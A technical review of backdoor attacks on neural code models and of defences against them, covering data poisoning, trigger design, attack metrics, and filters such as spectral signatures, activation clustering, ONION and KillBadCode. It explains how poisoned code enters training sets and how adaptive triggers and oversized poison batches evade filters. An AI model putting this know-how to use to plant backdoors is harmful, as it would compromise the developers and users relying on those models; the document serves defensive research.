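# Model-level and data-level backdoor defences: computing cost, clean accuracy and use on code models

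## Backdoors, the two kinds of defence and how they are measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise the model works as expected, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering a small share of the examples that somebody else will use to train a model. The model then learns the hidden behaviour along with its proper task. In an image classifier, the trigger may be a patch of a few pixels. In a code model, a neural network that classifies, searches, summarises, repairs or writes source code, it may be a variable name, a statement that never runs, or a particular coding style.

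Code models are vulnerable to backdoors because their developers train them on large amounts of public code that nobody has fully checked. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to get poisoned code into this training data. An attacker can publish a repository, propose a change to a popular project, or post snippets on a developer forum, and can inflate a repository's stars so that more people adopt it. These methods don't require access to the victim's machines.

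There are two broad kinds of backdoor defence. A data-level defence finds suspect examples and removes or cleans them, without changing the model or its training procedure. A model-level defence changes the training procedure, the weights (the numbers a model learns) or the architecture. Ye and colleagues prefer data-level defences for code because they argue that model-level defences often need a lot of computing and may harm the model's normal performance.

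### A poisoned defect detector

A defect detector labels a function defective or non-defective. Suppose an attacker wants it to pass vulnerable code. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the variable name `testo_init` as an example of a trigger for this. The attacker renames a variable to `testo_init` in each of several defective functions, changes their labels to "non-defective" and adds them to the training data.

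Training then reduces the model's total error on the clean and poisoned examples. Learning what defects look like from the clean examples is hard, but a single rare name predicts the label of every poisoned example, so the model learns that shortcut. Later the attacker submits a function with a real vulnerability and a variable called `testo_init`, and the detector labels it safe.

The renamed program still behaves as it did before. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020), say that a trigger should neither change what the code does nor break its syntax. They describe a backdoor as a pair of operations, one that inserts the trigger into the input and one that changes the correct output to the one the attacker wants. For the defect detector, the second operation always returns "non-defective". For a model that describes code in words, it might put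 "This method is thread safe" in front of an otherwise correct description.

### Measuring attacks and filters

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Devign, a standard collection of C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU, has 21,854 training examples, so a rate of 1% means about 219 altered functions. Ye and colleagues test rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *CodePurify* (2024), which presents a defence for code models, uses 1% and 5%.

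A backdoored model's clean accuracy is its performance on inputs without a trigger. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. To measure ASR on defect detection, *CodePurify* inserts the trigger into every defective function in the test set and counts how many the model then classifies as non-defective.

Papers define ASR differently, and the difference matters for weak classifiers. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi count every triggered input that receives the target output. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, count only the inputs whose prediction the trigger changed. A mediocre defect detector already misses many defective functions, so under the first definition even a trigger with no effect has an ASR above zero. A residual ASR of 20% after a defence, for example, may therefore come partly from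 the classifier's ordinary errors.

Filters have two measures of their own. Recall, which some papers call the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that a filter catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags. Because poisoned examples are rare, a filter with a modest FPR removes far more clean examples than poisoned ones. At a 1% poisoning rate on Devign, a filter with perfect recall and an FPR of 10% would remove all 219 poisoned functions and about 2,160 clean ones.

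"Clean accuracy" is a loose term for code tasks, since many have no single right label. Researchers take most of their tasks from a few public collections. One is *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which has 10 tasks across 14 datasets. The table shows four tasks that Chen and colleagues use, with the scores they report for CodeBERT, a small model pre-trained on code and text. These scores are from before any defence and without deliberate poisoning.

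| Task | What the model does | Measure of clean performance | CodeBERT's score | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Labels a function defective or not | Accuracy | 61.3% | Defective code passes as safe |
| Code search | Ranks snippets against a query in plain language | Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) | 81.6% | A bad snippet rises in the ranking |
| Code summarisation | Describes a function in a sentence | BLEU | 19.0 | A chosen word appears, such as "close" for "open" |
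| Code repair | Rewrites a buggy function | Exact match | 15.2% | A wrong symbol appears, such as `!=` for `==` |

*BadCS* (2023), a study of attacks on code search, defines MRR as the average inverse rank of the first correct result, where the inverse rank is 1 if the right snippet comes first, a half if second and a tenth if tenth. BLEU measures the overlap between short word sequences in the model's output and those in a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Exact match counts an output as correct only when it is identical to the reference fix. Papers in this field also use F1, which combines precision and recall, for detecting duplicated code, and CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to programs, for translation between programming languages and sometimes for repair.

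Code search also needs its own measure of attack strength, the average normalised rank (ANR). This is the rank of the triggered snippet divided by the length of the list, averaged over queries, so a lower value means a stronger attack. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), the attack starts from snippets halfway down the list. An ANR near 50% therefore means the trigger has no effect, and an effective defence should move the ANR back towards 50%.

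A one-point loss matters more on some of these scales than on others. Ye and colleagues report that the larger of Devign's two classes makes up 54.2% of the collection, so a detector that always predicted that class would score about 54%. CodeBERT scores 61.3%, only about seven points higher, so a one-point loss removes about a seventh of that margin. On code search, one point of MRR is a small fraction of the model's score.

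### When a defence acts

Researchers usually sort defences by the stage at which they act. Defences that act before training look for poisoned examples in the dataset. Researchers call them "pre-training defences", confusingly, because pre-training also means the first, general phase of training a language model. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such defence for code, KillBadCode. It looks for tokens whose deletion makes the surrounding code more predictable and discards the examples that contain them.

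Some defences act during training and make the shortcut harder to learn. DeCE, a method for code models, alters the loss function (the error that training minimises) so that the model does not fit the triggers too closely. Other defences work on a model that has already been trained. EliBadCode (Sun and colleagues, 2024) first searches the model for a string of tokens that behaves like a trigger, a step called trigger inversion. It then trains the model a little further to break the link between that string and the attacker's output, which is called unlearning.

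The last group of defences acts when the model is used. CodePurify tries to find and remove a trigger in each piece of code that a user submits. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) defends models that write Verilog, a hardware description language, while they generate output. Screening inputs leaves the backdoor in the model, and the EliBadCode paper points out that screening cannot show whether a model has a backdoor until a triggered input arrives.

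Defensive methods that act before training are data-level, and those that act during or after it are mostly model-level. Input screening is harder to classify. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count it as data-level because it filters examples and leaves the weights unchanged. Ye and colleagues use "data-level" only for removing poisoned samples before training.

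The stages are not cleanly separated either. According to the KillBadCode paper, most earlier filters for code train a model on the suspect data, backdoor included, use that model to pick out the poisoned examples, delete them, and train again. Two of the best-known filters, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, work this way. They look for a group of examples whose internal representations in the trained model differ from the rest.

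Papers therefore disagree about where these two belong. The EliBadCode paper places both before training. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for image classifiers, lists both as post-training. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 defence papers, puts Spectral Signatures among the in-training methods.

Some model-level defences also filter data. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a training method in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, relies on the fact that models fit poisoned examples faster than clean ones. It flags the examples whose error falls suspiciously early, then trains the model to forget them. Another method in the benchmark, DBD, first learns general features without using the labels, then picks out suspect examples by their error when it trains the classifier. Both methods are filters inside a modified training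 procedure. It makes sense to classify such methods by what they ultimately change. Spectral Signatures produces a smaller dataset for ordinary training, so it is data-level, while ABL replaces ordinary training, so it is model-level. This classification is a poor guide to how much computation a method needs, since the common type of data-level filter requires one complete training run before the real one starts.

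### Who can use which

What a defender can do depends first on what the defender holds. The table sets out five common positions.

| Defender | Filter the training data | Change the training | Edit the weights | Screen inputs at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects data and trains a model from scratch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Downloads a pre-trained model and fine-tunes it | Only the fine-tuning data | Only the fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
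| Downloads a finished model, or receives one from a contractor | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trains or fine-tunes through a closed service | Yes, before uploading | No | No | Yes |
| Sends queries to somebody else's closed model | No | No | No | Yes |

The third row is the situation that Sun and colleagues assume for EliBadCode, in which a user has taken a model from a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, or has paid an outside firm to train it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) likewise assumes a practitioner who checks a model before adopting it. Such a user can read and change every weight but has no training data to filter. Even a user who gave the firm clean data cannot rule out that the firm added poison. The user does need a trusted clean set, a small collection of examples known to be free of poison, because most repair methods use one.

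The fourth row covers the opposite case, in which customers train a model through a closed service. Abad and colleagues note that these customers can neither control nor inspect the resulting model. They can filter the data they upload and, after training, screen inputs with methods that do not need the model's internals. Only the service can carry out model-level defence.

### The case for filtering code, and the case against

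In a review of earlier work, Ye and colleagues write that model-level defences have shown promise for images and text but often require significant computing and may harm performance on clean inputs. They call data-level defences "a more practical solution for code models". They make these claims in one sentence, without citations.

Their experiments do not test the claim either. The paper presents a new attack that hides the trigger in coding style. It reports ASR, task performance and the true and false positive rates of four existing defences at detecting poisoned examples. It does not compare running times or measure how changing the training procedure or repairing the weights would affect clean performance. The claim is a plausible assumption that explains the paper's focus, but the paper gives no evidence for it.

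However, the paper's discussion of future defences calls for "model-level hardening" alongside better checks on data. It also dismisses one way of cleaning training data, having a large language model rewrite the code in a standard style, as too slow and expensive for collections of a million examples. By the paper's own account, then, a data-level defence can be the more expensive kind.

The main objection to a general preference for filtering is that defenders may not have access to the training data. Chen and colleagues stress that post-training defences work without the original data on models that are already trained or publicly available. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls defences that work only before training inefficient, because defenders more often face a finished model or one they can only query.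 Abad and colleagues also regard filtering as impractical for people who download pre-trained models, although they think the field has neglected the earlier stages, where defence can be more effective. Filtering may well be the better option for an organisation that assembles its own training set, but a company that fine-tunes a downloaded code model can check every example it adds and still inherit a backdoor from data it has never seen.

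## Filters that use a trained model's internal representations

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, before it produces an answer. This representation reflects the features on which the answer depends. In a backdoored model, the trigger is one of those features. The model may label both a clean function and a poisoned one "non-defective", but it uses different features to do so, and their representations may therefore differ. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are two methods for detecting this difference.

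### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced the method for image classifiers. The defender does the following:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the vector r_i that a late layer of the network produces for each.
3. Compute the average vector r̄ and subtract it from each r_i.
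4. Find the direction v along which these centred vectors vary most. In the language of linear algebra, v is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors.
5. Give each example the score s_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The score measures how far an example lies from the average along v, in either direction. It works because the poisoned examples are a small group that the trigger has shifted together. If ε is the poisoned share of a label and Δ is the distance between the clean and poisoned averages, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between those averages. When this increase is large compared with the examples' ordinary variance, v points roughly along that line and the poisoned examples get the highest scores.

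Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This condition requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart at ε = 10% and about 24.5σ apart at ε = 1%, which explains why rare poison is harder to find. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter can succeed with a smaller gap.

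The defender also has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and then removes 1.5 times that number from each label. The extra half allows for errors in the ranking, but it guarantees that the defender also removes some clean examples. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. If 250 poisoned images carry one of the labels, the method removes 375 images from every label, or 3,750 in all. Even a perfect ranking would therefore discard 3,500 clean images, 7% of the training set.

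This loss did no visible harm in the original experiments, which used 250 or 500 poisoned images. Before filtering, the networks put between 74% and 99.9% of triggered images in the attacker's class. After filtering and retraining, that share was within one percentage point of the share for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean images was between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.67% for the clean network. In the hardest of the main cases, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the retrained network put only 2% of triggered images in the attacker's class. A filter can therefore miss some poisoned examples, as long as too few remain for the model to learn the trigger.

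### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also sort the examples by label, but they use the last hidden layer and look for two groups instead of one direction. They compress each vector to ten numbers and apply k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters around central points. With the number set to two, k-means returns two clusters even when a label contains no poison. The defender therefore needs a second step to decide whether either cluster is poisoned, and the paper offers three:

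- **Reclassification.** Train a new model without the suspect cluster and let it classify that cluster. Clean examples mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from. If the most common other label outnumbers the original one, the cluster is probably poisoned.
- **Relative size.** Clean labels split into fairly even clusters, between 50/50 and 70/30 in the experiments. A much smaller cluster is suspicious.
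- **Silhouette score.** This number measures how well two clusters fit the data. The researchers suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the label is suspect.

The results were almost perfect. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, clustering separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of each class was poisoned. It also found every poisoned film review in a class where 10% were poisoned, though each ended with the same made-up signature. For traffic signs, the poisoned share was 15% or 33%, because the model did not learn the backdoor at 10% or less. All these shares are high for a code dataset, where attackers may need to poison only 1%.

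Spectral signatures removes a fixed number of examples, so if it ranks them poorly, the main effect is that poisoned examples stay in the data. Activation clustering has no fixed limit, and if it wrongly flags a clean label as poisoned, it can discard 30% to 50% of that label's examples.

### The arithmetic of rare poison

Any filter applied to N examples with a poisoning rate p misses N × p × (1 − recall) poisoned examples and removes N × (1 − p) × FPR clean ones, where FPR is the false positive rate. At a 1% poisoning rate, Devign has 219 poisoned examples (N × p) and 21,635 clean ones (N × (1 − p)).

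| Recall | FPR | Poisoned functions left | Clean functions lost | Poisoned share of the functions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2 | 216 | 50% |
| 90% | 1% | 22 | 216 | 48% |
| 90% | 5% | 22 | 1,082 | 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 22 | 2,164 | 8% |
| 50% | 1% | 110 | 216 | 34% |
| 50% | 10% | 110 | 2,164 | 5% |

A defender using spectral signatures who knew the exact number of poisoned functions would remove 328 functions from a label. If the ranking were perfect, these would include all 219 poisoned functions and 109 clean ones. When the target label is unknown, the defender must filter both labels, which raises the number of clean functions removed to 437, an FPR of about 2%.

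Poison can be far rarer than this in large language models' web-scale training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added a fixed number of documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which the 250 documents made up 0.00016%.

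The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents were equally long, the corpus would hold about 155 million documents, with one in 620,000 poisoned. A filter with 90% recall and an FPR of 1% would then remove 225 poisoned documents and 1.55 million clean ones. As on Devign, this is 1% of the clean data, which a developer could probably spare. But only about one in 6,900 of the removed documents would be poisoned, so nobody could realistically check them by hand. The condition that Tran and colleagues proved would require a gap of about 1,900σ between the clean and poisoned averages.

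The 25 surviving documents are probably too few to plant this backdoor, since even 100 were not enough. However, an attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 documents, about 0.0016% of the corpus, so that 250 survive. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. They studied simple behaviours, and a subtler one, such as inserting a particular vulnerability, may need a different number of examples.

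### What filtering did to code models

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, measured the effect of spectral signatures on clean performance. They poisoned 5% of 300,000 Python functions and trained three small code models, CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5, to summarise functions and, separately, to predict their names.

The study compares three triggers. With a fixed trigger, every poisoned function contains the same dead code, an `if` statement whose condition is never true. A grammar trigger is dead code that varies at random within a set of rules. AFRAIDOOR, the researchers' own attack, uses adaptive triggers. It renames the variables in each function, choosing names that make a small stand-in model more likely to produce the output the attacker wants, so the names differ between functions.

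In these experiments, the data-level defence of filtering and retraining hardly changed clean BLEU. Across the 18 combinations of task, model and trigger, the score rose in nine and fell in nine. The changes ranged from −0.79 to +0.59 and averaged about −0.06.

The filter also did little against AFRAIDOOR, which uses adaptive triggers. When it removed as many examples as the attacker had poisoned, it caught about 95% of the fixed and grammar triggers in the summarisation data but only 1.4% of the adaptive ones. Nearly all the functions it removed when the triggers were adaptive were clean, and the model did just as well without them. In the method-name data, it caught 89% of the fixed triggers, 75% of the grammar triggers and 30% of the adaptive ones. The filter also did worse when poisoned examples were rarer, and at a poisoning rate of 0.5% it found none of the grammar triggers on either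 task.

After the defence, AFRAIDOOR still had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 93% on summarisation and 77% on method names, compared with 10% for fixed triggers and 12% for grammar triggers across the two tasks. The low rates for fixed and grammar triggers probably overstate the benefit of cleaning the training data, because Yang and colleagues also filtered the test inputs and counted every flagged input as a failed attack. On method names, the filter caught 87.24% of fixed triggers in the training data, and CodeBERT's ASR fell by 87.24 percentage points. This match suggests that most of the drop came from filtering the test inputs and that the retrained model may have kept its backdoor.

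Activation clustering did badly against all three triggers. At a 5% poisoning rate on summarisation, the smaller cluster held between 42% and 48% of the data, compared with the 5% that a clean separation would give. For the fixed trigger, that cluster contained no poisoned functions, so discarding it would have removed almost half the clean data and left all the poisoned functions in the training set.

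### Tuning spectral signatures for code

Spectral signatures has several settings, and most studies of code have simply reused earlier choices. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had found that code needs more than one direction, so later researchers usually score examples on the top ten. In October 2025, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether this was a good choice. They varied three things:

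- the number of directions, from 1 to 50;
- the model that supplies the representations, CodeBERT or CodeT5;
- the share of the data removed, 10% or 15%.

The researchers tested each of the resulting 28 settings against fixed, grammar and adaptive triggers at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, for a total of 252 experiments on Python summarisation. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR of 100%. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they calculated ASR after filtering from only the remaining triggered inputs, so flagged inputs did not count as failed attacks.

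Another setting did better than the usual one for five of the nine attacks in the paper's results, although its text gives the number as six. In those five, the best setting lowered ASR by 50 points on average. The largest drop was for grammar triggers at 5%, from 100% to 4.3%. At 10%, grammar triggers still had an ASR of 99% even with the best setting.

The number of directions made a large difference at the lowest poisoning rate. The table gives the average ASR after filtering.

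| Poisoning rate | 1 to 3 directions | 10 to 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

Le and colleagues recommend using many directions when poison is rare and few when it is common. The evidence for using many is strong, but the evidence for using few consists of differences of about six and two points, well within the margins of error. The other settings mattered less. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered average ASR from 78% to 67%. CodeBERT's representations worked better against fixed and grammar triggers, and CodeT5's worked better against adaptive ones.

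The good result at 1% poisoning also depends on removing many more examples than were poisoned. Removing 10% of the dataset discards at least nine clean examples for each poisoned one, and removing 15% discards at least fourteen. On Devign, that would mean losing about 2,000 to 3,100 clean functions. Clean BLEU in the study stayed within about a point of the original model's 17.7, but the study's dataset was much larger than Devign.

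Defenders don't know the poisoning rate, so the paper suggests a way to estimate it. If the test data comes from the same suspect collection as the training data, a backdoored model will reproduce the attacker's sentence on the poisoned test examples, which raises its score. At a 10% poisoning rate, BLEU on such a test set rose from 17.7 to about 26. A score far above published results suggests heavy poisoning. If there is no such gap, the paper recommends assuming a low rate and using many directions.

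They also recommend comparing filters by negative predictive value, the share of the remaining examples that are clean, instead of recall. Researchers often use recall because it doesn't require retraining a model for every setting, but its rank correlation with the defence's real effect was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for negative predictive value. For a given poisoning rate and removal budget, each measure determines the other, so negative predictive value helps only in comparisons across rates or budgets. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so researchers who planted the poison themselves can calculate them, but a defender with an unknown dataset can't.

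A backdoor can still work when little poison remains. At a 5% poisoning rate, the best settings left 0.17% poison in the data for fixed triggers and 0.33% for adaptive ones. The fixed trigger still worked 28% of the time, while the adaptive trigger never did. Adaptive triggers seem harder to find but also harder to learn, which may explain why the two studies rank the attacks so differently. The filter in Yang and colleagues' study left nearly all the adaptive poison in place, while the larger budget here removed about 94% of it.

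A smaller test used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent code model. At a 1% poisoning rate, increasing the number of directions from 10 to 50 halved the ASR for grammar triggers (from 100% to 50%) and adaptive triggers (from 25% to 12.5%). The ASR for fixed triggers stayed at 100%, although the filter had removed more than 90% of them. These ASRs are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from very few test inputs.

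### Why code is harder to separate than images

Part of the difficulty comes from the tasks. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images are about 0.5% of the dataset but nearly 5% of the images with the target label, and the filter compares them only with other images with that label. In code summarisation, the output is free text, so there are no classes to divide the data into, and Yang and colleagues ranked all their functions together. Ranking them together makes the poisoned share smaller and the ordinary variation larger, and both weaken the signal. Defect detection has only two labels, so the 219 poisoned Devign functions would make up about 2% of their class.

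Ordinary properties of code can also make the trigger harder to detect. Le and colleagues examined the adaptive examples that their filter missed. With CodeBERT's representations at a 5% poisoning rate, the missed functions averaged 164 tokens, compared with 126 for the caught ones. With CodeT5's representations, the missed functions were shorter, at 44 tokens compared with 59. The researchers conclude that length and complexity affect the representations enough to cause filtering errors, and they call for representations that respond more to possible triggers.

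The form of the trigger also affects how the representations of poisoned examples are distributed. A patch of pixels looks the same in every poisoned image and shifts the representations in a common direction. Yang and colleagues argue that fixed dead code has a similar effect, whereas AFRAIDOOR's varied names keep the poisoned functions from clustering. Because the attack picks names associated with the target output, it also moves each function closer to clean examples with that output.

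Similar attacks also evade these filters on images, so the early successes partly reflect easy attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that do not show the trigger. The researchers ran spectral signatures on the class they knew contained the poison and let it flag 135 of 800 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the 100 poisoned ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned representations are hard to separate when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10.

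In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues tested 16 defences against 12 attacks on four image collections. They call the two filters "quite ineffective" on every collection and "not suitable for further usage". ASR after either filter generally rose with the poisoning rate, which they attribute to the larger number of poisoned images that the filters miss.

The benchmark's poisoning rates are not directly comparable with those in the original papers. Wu and colleagues poison up to 10% of the whole dataset, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, whereas the 10% in Tran and colleagues' experiments was a share of one label, or 500 images. If all 5,000 carry one target label, they are as numerous as the clean images with that label, and neither filter can treat the poison as a small minority.

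## Filters that read the code itself

A filter that looks for the trigger in the code itself can avoid the extra training run that spectral signatures and activation clustering require. Attackers tend to choose rare triggers because a common pattern already appears with many different outputs, so a model cannot easily learn to associate it with a new one. But rare triggers also stand out from the surrounding code.

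### Code naturalness

Code is repetitive. For example, the next token after `for (int i =` in a C program is usually `0`, and a model built only from counts of short token sequences can predict it. In 2012, Abram Hindle and colleagues called this regularity the "naturalness" of software. Sun and colleagues based their filter, KillBadCode, on this property.

KillBadCode uses a 4-gram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the three tokens before it. The model's cross-entropy on a snippet measures how badly it predicts that snippet. For tokens t_1 to t_N, the cross-entropy is

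e = −(1/N) × Σ log P(t_i | t_{i−3}, t_{i−2}, t_{i−1}).

Perplexity is the exponential of e. If the model gives every token in a snippet a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if each token were a choice among eight equally likely ones. If one token in a 20-token snippet instead has a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity rises to 11.4. In a 200-token snippet, the same token raises it only to 8.3.

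A fixed perplexity threshold would therefore miss triggers in long functions and flag harmless but unusual code in short ones. In Devign, Sun and colleagues found that poisoned functions had higher perplexity overall than clean ones, but no threshold separated the two groups well.

### ONION

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had already used perplexity to find triggers in ordinary text. It screens inputs when the model is in use. It calculates the perplexity p_0 of a sentence with GPT-2, a general-purpose language model. It deletes each word in turn, calculates the new perplexity p_i and scores the word as f_i = p_0 − p_i. Words that score above a threshold are probably out of place, so ONION removes them before the sentence reaches the model. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy on clean validation data.

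Across five attacks on text classifiers, ONION lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one. In a test with rare trigger words in film reviews, it found 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of the words it removed from triggered reviews were harmless. Clean accuracy in this test still fell by less than a point, because a classifier can usually label a review correctly with an ordinary word missing.

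Qi and colleagues also used ONION to clean training data. This lowered the ASR on BERT, a small language model, by 87 points when the triggers were single rare words, but by only 3 points when the trigger was a whole inserted sentence. The drop was smaller for the sentence because ONION left some of its words in place and the model learned those as the trigger. Some newer attacks also get past ONION when it screens inputs. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that two of them, Sleeper and Paraesthesia, kept an ASR of 98% to 100% on two text collections.

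ONION does much worse on code. Sun and colleagues adapted it to flag training examples and replaced GPT-2 with CodeLlama, an open code model with 7 billion parameters. Depending on the task, it flagged 63% to 80% of the clean examples on average but only 25% to 43% of the poisoned ones.

In one function where filtering went wrong, the trigger was a dead `if` statement. Deleting harmless tokens such as `static` and `uint8_t` lowered the perplexity, while deleting any single token of the trigger raised it. The dead statement is well-formed code, so removing one token breaks it and makes the sequence less predictable.

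The comparison is somewhat unfair to ONION. Sun and colleagues set its threshold to zero, whereas Qi and colleagues tuned it on clean data. ONION was also designed to delete words, and wrongly deleting a word usually does less damage than wrongly discarding a training example.

### How KillBadCode works

KillBadCode also deletes tokens one at a time, but it combines the results for the whole dataset before it decides which tokens are suspicious:

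1. Train a 4-gram model on about 2,000 clean snippets in the same programming language. The snippets need no labels, and training takes between 1 and 14 seconds.
2. Split every snippet in the suspect dataset into tokens with CodeLlama's tokeniser, which can divide a name into several pieces.
3. Calculate the cross-entropy e of a snippet, delete one token and calculate the new value e_i. If e_i is lower than e, record the fall, e − e_i, under that token. Ignore rises. Repeat for every token in every snippet.
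4. Add up the recorded falls for each distinct token over the whole dataset.
5. Treat the ten tokens with the largest sums as trigger tokens.
6. Delete every example that contains any of them.

The last step removes whole examples because a poisoned example also has a false label or output. If the filter deleted only the trigger from a defective function that the attacker had labelled "non-defective", the function would stay in the training data with the wrong label.

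Summing over the dataset helps because a trigger has to recur. In an example from Sun and colleagues, deleting the harmless token `hex` from one snippet lowered the cross-entropy more than deleting `rb`, a name fragment that serves as a trigger, but `rb` had by far the larger total over the whole dataset. The following table uses invented numbers for Devign at a 1% poisoning rate to show how this happens.

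| Token | Functions where deleting it helps | Average fall in cross-entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rb` (trigger) | 219 | 0.05 | 10.95 |
| `hex` (rare, harmless) | 20 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| `size` (common, harmless) | 1,500 | 0.002 | 3.0 |

A filter that checks each function separately cannot flag `rb` at 0.05 without also flagging `hex` at 0.08. The sum for `rb` is well above those for both harmless tokens.

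The same arithmetic suggests that the method could miss an attack that uses several fragments or poisons few functions. If the attacker divided the 219 functions among five fragments, each would have a sum of about 2.2, less than that of `size`. If the attacker poisoned only 20 functions, `rb` would have a sum of 1.0, the lowest of the three. A real dataset has thousands of distinct tokens, so a trigger with a small sum could fall outside the top ten. Sun and colleagues found 100% recall at every poisoning rate they tested, from 1% to 50%, but they did not test the much lower rates that can be enough to poison a large language model.

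KillBadCode picks ten tokens whatever the data contains, so it would discard some examples even from a clean dataset. When the trigger is a single token, the other nine tokens it picks are harmless.

### Results on four tasks

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on defect detection, clone detection (recognising duplicated code), code search and code repair, with 1% of the training examples poisoned. They used five kinds of trigger:

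- the fragment `rb` added to a name;
- one of five such fragments, chosen at random;
- a fixed piece of dead code;
- a grammar trigger (randomly varied dead code);
- a renamed variable.

Recall was 100% in all 20 combinations of task and trigger. The table gives averages over the five triggers, with the range of false positive rates (FPRs) in brackets. After filtering, the researchers fine-tuned CodeBERT on the remaining data. For code search, an average normalised rank (ANR) near 50% means the trigger has little effect.

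| Task | FPR | Attack, unfiltered → filtered | Attack on a model trained on clean data | Clean score, unfiltered → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 10.1% (3.0–23.4%) | ASR 99.2% → 33.5% | ASR 30.8% | Accuracy 61.90% → 61.65% |
| Clone detection | 9.1% (2.5–15.6%) | ASR 100% → 4.0% | ASR 1.6% | F1 98.20% → 97.93% |
| Code search | 6.1% (1.1–20.3%) | ANR 5.0% → 55.3% | ANR 47.2% | MRR 80.22% → 80.06% |
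| Code repair | 2.0% (0.5–3.8%) | ASR 100% → 3.8% | ASR 0% | BLEU 77.63 → 77.36 |

Filtering lowered the clean scores by less than 0.3 points on every task. On defect detection, the ASR was still 33.5% after filtering, but most of that reflects ordinary errors, since a model trained on clean data has an ASR of 30.8%. The same is true of StarCoder-1B, a larger code model, whose ASR was 57.4% after filtering and 57.8% when trained on clean data.

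The result for code repair is harder to explain. The attacker's intended output was a fixed malicious program, which a model trained on clean data never produced. After filtering, the model still produced it for 15.2% of the inputs with mixed name fragments. If the filter had really caught every poisoned example, the model should not have produced that program. Either some poisoned examples escaped the filter or the researchers counted successes loosely.

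The paper gives its highest FPR as 10.07%, but that is the average for defect detection. The FPR for renamed variables on that task was 23.4%. At that rate, filtering Devign would discard about 5,070 clean functions to remove 219 poisoned ones. The 20 individual rates average about 6.8%, although the abstract gives 8.3%. The paper also reports that 78% to 100% of the flagged examples were poisoned, which would fit a test with about as many poisoned as clean examples. At a 1% poisoning rate, only about a fifth of the flagged functions would be poisoned, even with an FPR of 3.8%.

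There are two ways to reduce these losses. Sun and colleagues suggest training a model on the filtered data, using it to predict the labels of the flagged examples and restoring those whose labels match the predictions. This lowered the FPR but takes extra time. *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds two checks instead. The first clears a suspect token unless it appears much more often with one label than with the others. The second keeps any example whose suspect tokens are essential to the code. In `get_credential_rb`, for instance, `rb` can be removed without changing the name's meaning, so the example remains suspect.

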